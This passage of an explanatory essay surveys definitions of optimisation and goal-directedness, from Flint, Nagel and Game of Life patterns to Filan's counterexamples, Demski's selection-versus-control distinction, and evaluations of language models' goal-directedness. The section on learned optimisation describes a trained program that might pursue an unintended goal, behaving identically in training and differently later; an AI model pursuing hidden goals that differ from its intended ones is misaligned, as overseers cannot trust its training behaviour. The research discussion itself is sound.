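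They also describe purposeful behaviour without feedback, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for the snake to correct once it has begun. Flint's definition fits such cases badly, because the snake misses if the frog jumps away during the strike.

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, describe how later philosophers developed the idea. In 1950 Gerd Sommerhoff required goal-directed systems to adjust their behaviour to reach their target, and in 1953 Richard Braithwaite emphasised that they reach it in varied circumstances. In the 1970s Ernest Nagel combined two properties, persistence and plasticity. Persistence is the tendency to return to a path towards the goal after a disturbance, as a torpedo does when noise from passing whales has diverted it. Plasticity is the tendency to find such a path from different starting points, as the torpedo does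 whether it is launched from the south or the west. Persistence corresponds closely to Flint's recovery from disturbance, and plasticity to his basin of attraction.

The best-known objection is that a marble in a bowl has both properties, yet few people would say it has a goal. Nagel answered that a goal-directed system must have several parts that respond to one another. When the target ship moves, the sound reaches the torpedo from a new angle, and other parts of the torpedo respond by turning the rudder. The marble has no such mechanism. The biologist Ernst Mayr similarly distinguished systems that follow an internal program from those that merely obey natural laws.

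Requiring a mechanism leads to other problems. Lee and McShea cite Israel Scheffler's objection that people can look for something that doesn't exist, such as the Holy Grail. The Grail can't send signals to correct their course, so negative feedback from the goal can't be what makes their search goal-directed. Douglas Ehring objected that Nagel's account also excludes impossible goals, because Nagel required a system to be capable of reaching its goal.

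Flint can accept that the marble counts as an optimising system, since his definition doesn't imply that the marble has a goal. The marble is less robust than the torpedo and much harder to retarget. The Grail is a harder case for him, because a knight who spends his life looking for it never gets any closer. He and his surroundings are therefore not an optimising system with the Grail as its target, however cleverly he searches. This is acceptable in a definition of what systems bring about, but it means that the definition can't also be used to identify what someone is trying to do.

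More recently, McShea looked for a structure that goal-directed systems share, instead of continuing the search for necessary and sufficient conditions. He proposes that each one moves within a larger "field" that guides it. For example, the changing concentration of chemicals around a bacterium guides it towards food, and a wall guides someone feeling their way to a light switch in the dark.

Lee and McShea measure persistence by how much more often something moves towards its goal than it would by chance. Suppose a bacterium moving along a line takes 70% of its steps towards food, when chance alone would give 50%. They measure plasticity by how much each extra unit of starting distance lengthens the journey, compared with going straight there. Because this bacterium gets only 40 steps closer to the food for every 100 it takes, each extra millimetre of starting distance adds 2.5 millimetres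 to its journey on average, compared with 1 millimetre if it went straight there.

In this simple example, persistence determines plasticity. But when Lee and McShea measured both properties in real bacteria moving towards a chemical and in a person following heat to its source, they found that the two seemed partly independent. This could happen if, for example, the signal is too faint to follow at a distance but easy to follow close by. They conclude that goal-directedness is a matter of degree and may have several components. Their measures don't show whether something is goal-directed at all, and Lee and McShea set no minimum score.

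They also had a mathematical reason for not just asking whether a system reaches its goal. In one or two dimensions, even something that moves at random will eventually reach any given point, unless barriers block it. Flint's definition therefore needs to require more than eventual arrival. Requiring a system to stay in its target set would exclude a random walker, which soon wanders off again.

In the recent paper *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama treat goals as temporary attractors. For behaviour to be goal-directed, they require that it compensate for disturbances, and also that an action begin in relation to a goal and end suitably, by succeeding and moving on, by persisting or by giving up coherently. By this standard, compensating for a push is not enough to make a marble goal-directed.

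### Choosing the states, the target and the time limit

Flint's target has to be smaller than the basin, but he doesn't specify how much smaller. The requirement excludes a bottle cap, which only keeps water where it already is. A reader objected that it also excludes a machine whose only goal is to keep a chess set in one position for as long as possible, and which has no further goal once someone disturbs the set. Such a machine might do a lot to prevent disturbances, but it never moves anything into a smaller set of states.

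Another reader argued that no closed physical system can meet the requirement, because disorder in a closed system tends to increase. If mushrooms grow in a sealed box of soil, air and spores, their growth gives off heat, and the atoms could be arranged in more ways at the end than at the beginning. The same problem applies to the ball, which stops because friction turns its motion into heat. The exact movements of the molecules around it still depend on where it started. If we describe every atom, there are as many possible final states as starting states, so the target is small only if we describe the ball's position and ignore the heat.

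This is a serious problem for Flint, who insists on describing systems physically, down to the atoms of the computer that runs his program. Yudkowsky could ignore waste heat because people don't care about it. Flint's definition doesn't refer to anyone's preferences, so he needs some other reason to describe a system one way rather than another.

Closed systems also run down. The builders in the chamber will eventually run out of food, and after a very long time their house will decay into a uniform gas. Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power or requiring the tendency to last only until a specified time. A system with an outside source of power is no longer closed, so the time limit fits his definition better. *Defining optimization* describes a similar problem with ergodic systems, whose paths eventually spread over all the states they can reach. Such a system cannot stay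 in a target forever, so Dovetail concludes that optimisation can be a temporary property of a system's path.

If observers can choose any target they like, even very simple physical systems count as optimising systems. A metal bar that is hotter in one place evens out to a uniform temperature, wherever the heat started. A black hole in the middle of a galaxy tends to pull in the surrounding matter, and Flint agreed that it counts when a reader raised the case. Another reader argued that whether a system counts depends mostly on the observer's sense of which states belong together. Uniform temperature seems like a natural target, but a list of a thousand unrelated arrangements does not.

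Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively from either a system's behaviour or its internal states. The satellite and billiard table examples support them up to a point, since the verdict depends on how we describe the system. But once we have chosen the states, the target and the time limit, we can test objectively whether the system returns to the target after a push.

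A target set also poorly fits aims that have no end point. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible will always try to go faster, so no state counts as reaching the target. Several readers suggested replacing the target set with a utility function or a ranking of states. Flint worried that every system would then qualify, because one can always find a ranking that the system moves up. A reader replied that a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe would not qualify, because nothing changes there, unless we allow rankings that treat all states as equal. Flint became more open to rankings, but he still wanted a measure of how tightly they constrain what a system does.

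### Eaters and gliders

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar tried to define Flint's terms exactly in a much simpler world. The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, takes place on an infinite grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives only if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live only if exactly three are.

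| Flint's example | Pattern in Life | What the pattern does | Optimising system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Block, a square of four live cells | Stays as it is, but most cells added next to it destroy it | No |
| Satellite | Glider, which moves diagonally | Doesn't return to its path after a collision | No |
| Ball in a valley | Eater | Absorbs gliders that hit it and regains its shape | Yes |
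| Valley with a robot | Moving eater (hypothetical) | Would look for other patterns to absorb | Yes |

The verdict on the block is too strict, because the block does have a basin of attraction, though a very small one. If one of its four cells dies, the empty cell has three live neighbours, so it comes back to life at the next step.

Krakovna and Kumar represent a pattern's surroundings as a "context", a board into which they insert the pattern. A pattern is robust for a property P within a set of contexts C if the board reaches a state with property P from every context in C. For example, an eater is robust for "nothing on the board but the eater" within contexts that contain only gliders heading towards it. The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts within which the pattern is robust for P. A context can include a glider that will hit the pattern a hundred steps later, so Krakovna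 and Kumar don't treat disturbances separately.

A pattern is retargetable for a set of properties if, for each property, some small change to the pattern makes it robust for that property within the same contexts. Krakovna and Kumar's example is a glider gun, which fires a stream of gliders. Rotating the gun makes it fire into a different quarter of the board. This changes many cells but takes very little to describe, so whether it is a small change depends on how one measures size. Krakovna and Kumar consider several measures for changes, targets and contexts but don't settle on any, so their definitions don't yet give a number for how strongly a pattern optimises.

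They also found that the definition of robustness is too broad. They had originally treated the empty board as an optimising system, since small groups of stray cells die out and leave it empty again. They then realised that any finite pattern recovers in the same way if the stray cells are far enough away, so every finite pattern would count as an optimising system.

Krakovna and Kumar suspect that robustness and retargetability may conflict. A pattern in the Game of Life can work as a computer, and changing its input changes the result it will produce. But a passing glider might also change the input, so the same feature that makes the pattern retargetable makes it less robust. The conflict seems avoidable if the changes that retarget a system are unlikely to happen by accident, as with a robot whose memory only its owner can alter.

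In the Game of Life, unlike in the physical world, different boards can lead to exactly the same board. Once an eater has absorbed a glider, there may be no trace of where the glider came from. A target in Life can therefore be smaller than its basin even when every cell is described. This makes the eater a better example of Flint's definition than the ball, but even if the definition works in Life, it may not work for physical systems.

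### Whether attractors count

Dovetail accepts that even dull attractors are optimisers. *Defining optimization* acknowledges that people are usually interested in optimisation because it is surprising or impressive, and that a simple system settling into an attractor is neither. Dovetail answers that the more interesting optimisers are agents. Altair says in *About this wiki* that he initially wrote all the pages himself and that others working with Dovetail may disagree.

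Dovetail's page *Optimization* uses Altair's definition, in which a system optimises if it moves up an ordering of states. This definition doesn't need a small target set, so it covers the traveller who always wants to go faster. Robustness and retargetability become measures of an optimising system's strength instead of part of its definition, and they apply only if one can locate an optimiser within the system. Dovetail uses "optimization power" for the amount of optimisation per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics, whereas Yudkowsky uses it for the total number of bits.

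Counting systems with attractors as optimising systems avoids the need to distinguish a marble from a torpedo, but it makes the term very broad. One of Flint's readers argued that it would include bacteria spreading an infection and a climate that keeps warming itself, which call for quite different responses than a capable agent does. On this reader's view, an agent must also be able to learn, so that it can reach its goal in many different environments without knowing beforehand which one it is in. A ball doesn't meet this requirement because, although it reaches the bottom of whatever valley it is in, it can't learn to get past a barrier.

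## Does making things go better make something an optimiser?

One way to find which part of a system does the optimising is to remove a part and see how much worse things go. On the difference-making definition, something optimises an objective to the extent that the objective scores higher than it would if that thing were missing or its parts were scrambled. The dispatcher meets this definition because the van would drive further without her. Yudkowsky's measure is also a difference-making measure when its baseline is a world without the system.

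Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, argues that the definition fails because some things make a large difference without optimising anything, and some optimisers make no difference or even make things worse.

### The bottle cap and the liver

A bottle's cap makes a large difference to how much water stays inside, because without it the water would slowly evaporate, or spill when someone knocked the bottle over. Filan, who credits the example to Demski, doesn't think the cap is optimising anything. It is just a rigid object, and the optimiser was whoever designed it to keep the water in.

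The usual reply is that a bottle cap fails Yudkowsky's description-length condition, because "a rigid disc that fits the neck" describes it more simply than any goal does. Filan accepts this but is uneasy about relying on it. He thinks a program should still count as an optimiser if it pursues its objective imperfectly, in complicated ways that anyone could predict from its source code.

His other example is his own liver, which is hard to describe mechanically. If it stopped working, he would die and earn nothing, so his bank balance would be much lower. Given how the rest of his body works, it is also hard to think of anything his liver could do that would make him much richer. By the difference-making definition, the liver is excellent at optimising his bank balance, but it seems more accurate to say that it removes toxins and makes proteins and digestive chemicals.

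One reader replied that an optimiser produced both the cap and the liver, so the definition might at least identify things that are "downstream" of an optimiser. Filan agreed that this mattered but thought the definition still covered too much. There would be no Holiday Inns without natural selection or the Earth's crust, and neither is downstream of anyone who wants more Holiday Inns. The reader then added that the optimiser must be among the thing's causes. That excludes the Earth's crust, but the definition then covers products of optimisation, which may not be optimisers themselves.

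Another reader pointed out that the liver affects the bank balance only through its owner's health, so health is a better candidate for its objective. But the liver affects health only through particular chemical changes, so by the same reasoning its objective would be exactly those changes. To avoid this, the reader suggested penalising complicated objectives. A layman would then say the liver's objective is health, while a medical scientist, who finds the chemistry simple, would say it is removing toxins.

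Flint avoids the problem by not singling out a part of the system. He could treat the man, his job and his bank as one system without deciding whether the liver is optimising. But *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that this leaves open which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment. Flint's idea of retargetability doesn't obviously help identify the agent, since changing almost any part of a system changes what it brings about.

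A further reply is that real optimisers succeed in many more environments. One reader imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, which would stay on the bottle however hard people tried to remove it, whereas an ordinary cap stays on only if nobody unscrews it. Someone objected that the comparison depends on how one counts and weights environments. For example, a boulder would probably do better than a person at staying in one place for a year in most circumstances likely to arise.

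### The Go player and the master

Filan later looked for optimisers that fail the definition. His *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a thought experiment about moral responsibility. A woman decides to shoot someone and does so. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have made her shoot if she had decided not to. The chip never activates, and she seems responsible for the shooting even though she could not have avoided it.

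In Filan's version, he is playing Go and choosing moves that make him more likely to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if he vanishes or starts playing very badly. Suppose Filan has a 60% chance of winning and Shin would have a 99% chance. Removing Filan would raise his side's chances by 39 percentage points, so the definition implies that he is optimising for defeat, even though he is trying to win and is fairly good at it.

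Filan thinks that Flint's definition handles this case, though perhaps only if his opponent is weaker than he is. The game then tends towards a win for him from many positions, but it doesn't if the opponent is much stronger, however hard Filan thinks about his moves.

A reader was less sure that the counterexample works. If Filan only wants his side to win, he falls short by not letting Shin play. If he wants to win by himself, or to enjoy the game, he may be optimising well for that. The reader would allow only simple goals, so that people can't explain every behaviour this way.

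This reply assumes that Filan knows about Shin. The reader acknowledged the problem and illustrated it with a woman who has lived all her life in a room with one button. People outside have given her overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it destroys them. She loves paintings, so she presses it often. Someone who inferred her goal from the results would conclude that she wants to destroy paintings.

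To identify her goal correctly, we have to consider what the button would do in the other worlds where she could have received the same evidence, and assign probabilities to those worlds. If we use the same probabilities for everyone, people whose beliefs differ from those probabilities will look foolish. If we use her own, we first have to work out what she believes, which the reader considers the core problem.

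### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski thinks the word "optimiser" covers two different things, which he calls selection and control. Selection means generating candidates, scoring them and keeping the best. His example is simulated annealing, a search method that repeatedly alters a candidate at random and sometimes accepts a worse one so that it doesn't get stuck. Control means steering a single course of events as it happens, with no second try. His example is a heat-seeking missile, which has to use its sensor readings to steer towards its target on its only flight.

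At the delivery firm, the dispatcher selects when she compares rounds on a map, and the driver controls when he finds a road closed and takes another. The dispatcher's optimisation is easier to measure because her alternatives and objective are explicit, so we can compare her choice with a random round. The driver takes only one route, so to measure his optimisation we have to imagine the routes he might have taken instead, and perhaps guess what he was trying to do.

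Demski thinks we should be able to define a measure of "control power" that scores bottle caps very low and thermostats high, since a thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it, while a cap has almost no sensors and no way to respond. He compares plants to very complicated thermostats that achieve a lot without any explicit target. One of Filan's readers similarly required an optimiser to sense the state of something, have at least two ways to affect it, and use what it senses to increase some objective. This works quite well for the liver, which senses the state of the blood but not its owner's bank balance, and so would not count as optimising the balance.

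Many systems combine selection and control. A chess program has to control the game, since it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by searching through possible continuations. The search can only be as good as the program's model of the game, but the program's success depends on what happens in the actual game. Selection can also produce controllers, as natural selection produced plants. A good search method also involves some control, because each candidate takes time to test and the method has to choose which to test next.

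Demski tries several ways to make the distinction between selection and control exact, but none fully satisfies him. He considers whether selection has better feedback, but a thermostat with perfect readings would still be a controller. His best test is whether only the final result matters, as in selection, or every outcome along the way matters, as in control. A gambler choosing between slot machines is controlling by this test, because every pull costs money, even though no pull changes the machines. But natural selection doesn't count as selection by this test, because it works through real organisms living and dying. Demski ends up suspecting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two types of system.

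He also describes control as what remains of a search when testing options takes too many resources. One reader thought this was backwards. To heat a hot tub from 60°F to 102°F, you could test many patterns of switching the heater on and off, but none will beat leaving it on until the water is warm enough. On this view, people search when they don't know a rule that gives the best result directly.

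### Search inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper that prompted Demski's essay, defines optimisers by their internal search, so its definition covers only selection. Evan Hubinger and his co-authors add that whether a system is an optimiser depends on which algorithm it runs, not on what it achieves.

The definition gives plausible answers in Filan's cases. The bottle cap doesn't run an optimisation algorithm, and the liver doesn't appear to run one that searches for ways to make money. The Go player imagines possible moves and compares them, so he is an optimiser whoever is standing behind him. But the definition excludes plants and thermostats, and probably any missile that calculates its course from a formula. Demski objects that some of these are powerful optimisers. The same problem arises with the program that finds the square root of two by solving an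 equation. Flint's definition excludes that program too.

Hubinger defended the definition on AXRP, Filan's podcast, in 2021. He and his colleagues wanted to know how often machine learning produces programs that are themselves optimisers, and he argued that behaviour during training can't answer this. For example, a program that learns to solve small mazes with a green arrow at the exit could have learned to go to the exit or to go to the arrow. Its behaviour in training would be the same either way, and would differ only in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere in the middle. Similarly, a program that searches and one that follows rules of thumb might behave identically in training and differently later.

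Filan replied that training mostly selects for behaviour, so it might be easier to predict how a program will behave than how it will work inside. Hubinger agreed that training focuses on behaviour. But he argued that if two programs behave identically in training, whatever favours one over the other must depend on how they work inside, for instance on which is simpler.

Filan also favours a definition based on internal workings, because one of the main uses of a definition would be to recognise an optimiser from its code before running it. In a later review of his bottle-cap argument, he said that, as far as he knew, nobody had found a definition that meets this need and avoids his counterexamples.

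### Whether a goal is the better description

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use only a system's behaviour and compare two ways of describing it. A "device" description gives a rule for turning inputs into outputs. An "agent" description gives a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. If an observer considers the two equally likely beforehand, then after watching the system:

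P(agent) = G ÷ (G + D)

Here G is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions, taken together, and D is its probability under the device descriptions. Simpler descriptions can get more weight in both cases. This turns Yudkowsky's description-length condition into a calculation.

Orseau and colleagues tested this with a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. In the device descriptions, each move depended only on the triangle's last move and what was directly in front of it, which still allows about 280 trillion rules.

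The odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent when the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, and more than 200 million to 1 in favour of a device when it ran in circles for 25 steps. The triangle didn't have to be efficient to look like an agent. On one run it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, and the odds still favoured an agent by about 98,000 to 1.

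The results also depended on which goals the observer considered. On another run, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then change goals. It looked like a device if the observer assumed that goals never change, but like an agent if the observer allowed for a change of goal. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the method favoured describing it as a device by about 12 to 1, although neither description predicted its moves well.

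A thermostat is a borderline case of an optimiser. It can be described by a rule, "if it's too cold, turn on the heating", or by a goal, "keep the room near 20°C". The two descriptions are about equally simple, so neither has a clear advantage.

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to this approach. If a system only makes one yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already so short that no goal can make it shorter. And because the method uses only what a system actually does, it could misclassify an accident as an agent, such as a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Orseau and colleagues could answer that "a rock of this size" is also a very short description. The objection seems stronger for accidental fits that are hard to describe mechanically, as with Filan's liver.

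One of Filan's readers argued that if calling something an agent depends on the observer, the label may only reflect the observer's ignorance. The reader's example was the bubbles in boiling water, which travel, grow, split and die rather like bacteria. People don't think of bubbles as agents, the reader said, because they understand the physics and can make more whenever they like. Filan answered that he could fully understand and build a machine that runs a standard algorithm for choosing between uncertain options, and it would still seem to be optimising.

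### Whether the system would act differently

Kenton and colleagues propose a causal test, in which an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock in the pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it fails the test.

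Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It heads left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q and on the left otherwise. The causal diagram has three nodes:

choice → position → cheese

Kenton and colleagues then add a node for how each step works: the mouse's rule for choosing, the slipperiness of the ice, and the placing of the cheese. If changing the ice or the cheese would change the mouse's rule, they draw an arrow from that node to the rule. They use these arrows to work out which variables are decisions and which are the objectives of those decisions.

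In their example, p is 75% and q is 90%. A mouse that heads right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, which is 70%. The table shows this result and how it changes when p, q or both change.

| Goes where it meant to (p) | Cheese on the right (q) | Chance of cheese if it heads right | Chance of cheese if it heads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
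| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the changes will head right in the first case, left in the next two and right again in the last. A clockwork mouse that always heads right does just as well in the first case, so success in that case doesn't show whether a mouse is an agent. When the cheese moves to the left, the clockwork mouse still heads right and usually misses it.

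The real mouse also has to find out about the change, for example through many trials on the new ice. If someone changes the ice only once, after the mouse has settled on its rule, the mouse will act as before.

This test gives sensible answers in Filan's cases. If employers started paying sick people more than healthy ones, his liver would keep removing toxins, so it isn't optimising for his wealth. If he learned that the loser of the Go game would get the prize, he might well start playing to lose, and would do so for the same reasons whether or not Shin was there.

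A thermostat on its own fails the test. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about programs trained by trial and error. These programs usually can't adapt once training ends, but training in a different environment would have produced different programs. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that makes them. This supports the reader who wanted to trace the cap and the liver back to an optimiser.

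### A table that plays perfectly

Suppose someone works out the best move in every position of a board game and writes them all down in a table. For noughts and crosses, the table needs fewer than 6,000 rows. A table for chess would be too large for anyone to store, but in either game, a machine that looked up each move in such a table would play perfectly without considering any alternatives.

The machine is an optimiser by the difference-making definition, since its side would do worse if someone played random moves instead. It is also part of an optimising system in Flint's sense when it plays weaker opponents, because it has a good reply to any position they reach. Demski would presumably call it a controller that does no selecting. It isn't an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, although whoever compiled the table probably used an optimiser to do it.

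Orseau and colleagues discuss a similar system, part of the Go program AlphaGo. AlphaGo normally combined several methods, including searching through future moves, but one of its neural networks could play at a high level without any search. A mechanical description of this network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the description "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. By this reasoning, the perfect table should count as an agent too.

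However, a short program could generate the whole table by working through every possible game. If any program is allowed as a device description, the observer can describe the device as "whatever this program would output", which is nearly as short as the description of the goal. Orseau and colleagues recognise this problem and propose taking computing time into account, which makes a short but extremely slow program a less attractive description.

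The table fails Kenton and colleagues' test because it would keep giving the old moves if the rules changed so that a checkmated player won. But a larger table, with separate rows for each version of the rules, would switch to the right moves once the change was included in its input. It would then seem to pass, since Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because they adapt when someone tells them that the consequences have changed. The causal test is more reliable than watching a system in one setting, but it still depends on what the system would do and not on how it works inside.

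Altair has asked when good behaviour implies that a system has the structure of an agent, such as a model of the world, a goal, and some way to choose actions that serve the goal. The table shows that good behaviour alone does not imply this. But tables quickly become impractical, since one that responds to ten yes-or-no facts needs 1,024 rows, and one that responds to a hundred needs about 10³⁰. A system of reasonable size that does well in so many situations must therefore exploit patterns in them. This makes it plausible, but does not prove, that the system contains something like a model of the world.

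Jonathan Richens and his colleagues prove part of this in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They consider an agent that receives a goal as input and acts in an environment it can fully observe, where what happens next depends only on the present state and the agent's action. The agent must stay within a fixed distance of the best possible performance across a sufficiently varied set of simple goals, such as bringing the environment into a particular state. They show that any such agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, which one can work out from its goals and choices.

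Choices can reveal a model. Suppose a robot is about to pull a lever 100 times, and each pull may open a door. It first steps left to bet that the door will open at most k times, or right to bet that it will open more than k times. If the robot always makes the better bet, and steps right for every k up to 69 but left from 70 upwards, the door must open on about 70% of pulls. Anyone could learn this from the robot's choices without looking inside it.

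But the theorem doesn't show that the model is a separate part of the agent, or that the agent uses it to plan. A huge table with good answers for all the goals would also meet the theorem's conditions, with its model spread across the rows. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" is still an ambiguous term, and that even a policy for choosing actions can count as containing one implicitly. So the theorem answers Altair's question about what a capable agent must know, under rather idealised conditions, but it doesn't establish whether the agent searches.

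### Measuring goal-directedness

Other researchers have tried to measure how goal-directed a system is instead of deciding whether it counts as an optimiser. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues score a system by how much better a goal predicts its actions than random guessing does. A mouse that heads towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits, and one that always does scores 1 bit. A mouse that always heads away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the goal of avoiding the cheese predicts its behaviour perfectly.

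One test of the measure used a program that had to cross a small grid to a goal square without being blown off a cliff. A perfect program's score fell when the goal was enlarged from one square to four, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of aiming for it. But the score stayed high when it was calculated for whichever goal best fitted the program's behaviour. The program went to the nearest of the goal squares, so its behaviour looked aimed at those alone.

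The score depends heavily on which outcomes one considers. Any system that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the highest score if its goal can be to perform exactly those actions. The paper therefore warns that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little. Because the measure uses only behaviour, the perfect table would score as highly as a player who thought through every move.

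Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that many such measures confuse goal-directedness with ability. They compare a system's actual performance with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) ÷ (best possible with its abilities − random)

For example, suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 centimetres on average, the model's abilities would allow 17, and it achieves 16.5. It scores 0.75 because it gained 1.5 of the 2 centimetres it could have gained over random choices. The maximum is based on what the model is capable of, so a height it could never reach doesn't lower its score.

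Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The models could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement was typically off by about a tenth of the block's height. The researchers first tested the models on each part of a task separately, such as finding the height of a single block, to estimate their abilities. They then set tasks that combined these parts, with three, four or five blocks, and repeated each test 30 times.

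Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement, but did no better than the others when they also had to work out what to build. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but not enough to bring its performance up to what its abilities allowed.

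The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four larger tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable about them. But it measures only commitment to the goal in the instructions. A model that learned in training to keep its answers short might stop measuring early because it was pursuing that goal instead. The tests also left out models that reason at length before answering, because those models often made up the simulated world's replies. All eight models tested are now well behind the leading ones, so we can infer little about current systems from the scores.

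Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also examined a model's internals in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, with layouts ranging from no inner walls to a full maze. The model chose an optimal move every time on open grids but only 67% of the time in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, which doesn't change its difficulty, made no significant difference.

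They then added a key. When the model needed it to open a door, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up on 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistakes were moves towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Measuring only how often the model reached the goal would have missed this, since it still succeeded on 98.9% of runs.

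To find out how the model represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network to reconstruct it from the model's internal activity. The network identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. About 58% of the model's mistakes on the real grid would have been optimal moves on the reconstructed one. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

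This is suggestive, but moves can also fit a wrong map by chance. On an open grid, for example, two of the four possible moves often lead closer to the goal. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one. The reconstructed grid fitted better when the analysis allowed for several possible positions of the model and the goal, but then more moves also counted as optimal.

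Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves by replacing part of its internal activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the points where they had read the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, either at the words describing the grid or just before the model gave its move. So they have not yet shown that the model uses the map they found to choose its moves.

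## Do optimised systems do better by definition?

People use "optimised" in three ways, and the claim that optimised systems do better means something different in each. The word can mean that a system now scores above the baseline, that some process improved its score, or that it is disposed to score well and would usually do so again. These often occur together, so people with evidence for one can easily assume another.

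Suppose a woman matches all six numbers in a lottery that draws six from 49. Her ticket is one of 13,983,816 possible combinations, so it scores 23.7 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. If "optimised" only means scoring above the baseline, the ticket is highly optimised, and by definition it did better than a typical ticket. But nothing improved her choice of numbers, and her next ticket will have the same chance as anyone else's.

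If "optimised" means that some process improved a system's score, then by definition an optimised system scores better than it did before. Whether it does better than its rivals is an empirical question. The dispatcher improved on the printed list, but the driver who knows the town might have done better without her.

If "optimised" means disposed to score well, an optimised system does better on average by definition, but not every time. Suppose a loaded die lands on six half the time and on each other number a tenth of the time. It averages 4.5, compared with 3.5 for a fair die, but when the two are thrown together, the fair die still lands higher a quarter of the time.

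Something can also do well reliably without any process having improved it. A tree that falls across a stream in a storm may make a better footbridge than the one the council built. Unlike the lottery ticket, it will probably do as well tomorrow, because it is long, wide and strong. A system does well reliably because of features like these, however it came to have them. A history of improvement is evidence of such features, but a good score doesn't prove that a system was improved, as the dispute over the genetic code shows.

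### The survival of the fittest

Biologists have faced a similar problem with "the survival of the fittest", a phrase Herbert Spencer coined in 1864 that people often use to sum up Darwin's theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, opponents of the theory have long objected that biologists define the fittest organisms as those that reproduce most, which would make the principle mean only that organisms with more offspring have more offspring. Some biologists did define fitness this way. In 1968 C. H. Waddington called the fittest individuals those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation".

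In the late 1970s Robert Brandon, and separately Susan Mills and John Beatty, replied that fitness is a propensity, meaning a disposition to produce certain results with certain probabilities. An organism can be fit without ever reproducing, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. If lightning kills a well-camouflaged moth before it breeds, while a conspicuous one survives, the camouflaged moth was still fitter.

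If being fitter means being likely to have more descendants, a fitter organism can still end up with fewer. But the principle "If x is fitter than y, x will probably have more descendants" is then close to a definition. The philosopher Elliott Sober accepts that the principle may be a necessary truth, but thinks it can still help to explain how evolution turns out.

*Fitness as a Function* makes the related objection that a propensity to dissolve hardly explains dissolving, and at best points to an explanation. Sugar dissolves because water molecules pull its molecules apart, and the moth survives because its wings match the bark it rests on. Similarly, saying that a system did well because it was disposed to do well explains little unless one also identifies the features responsible.

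Propensities are also hard to measure. Suppose biologists expect two populations to leave offspring in a ratio of 7 to 3, but the actual ratio is 5 to 5. Either the estimate was wrong or the difference was due to chance. Earlier counts alone can't show which, because the 7 to 3 ratio may also have been due to chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore returns to an older idea of fitness as how well an organism copes with its surroundings, which one could in principle assess without counting offspring. But nobody can list all the problems an organism faces in its environment, or combine its success at solving them into one number.

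### Better on average, or better in most cases

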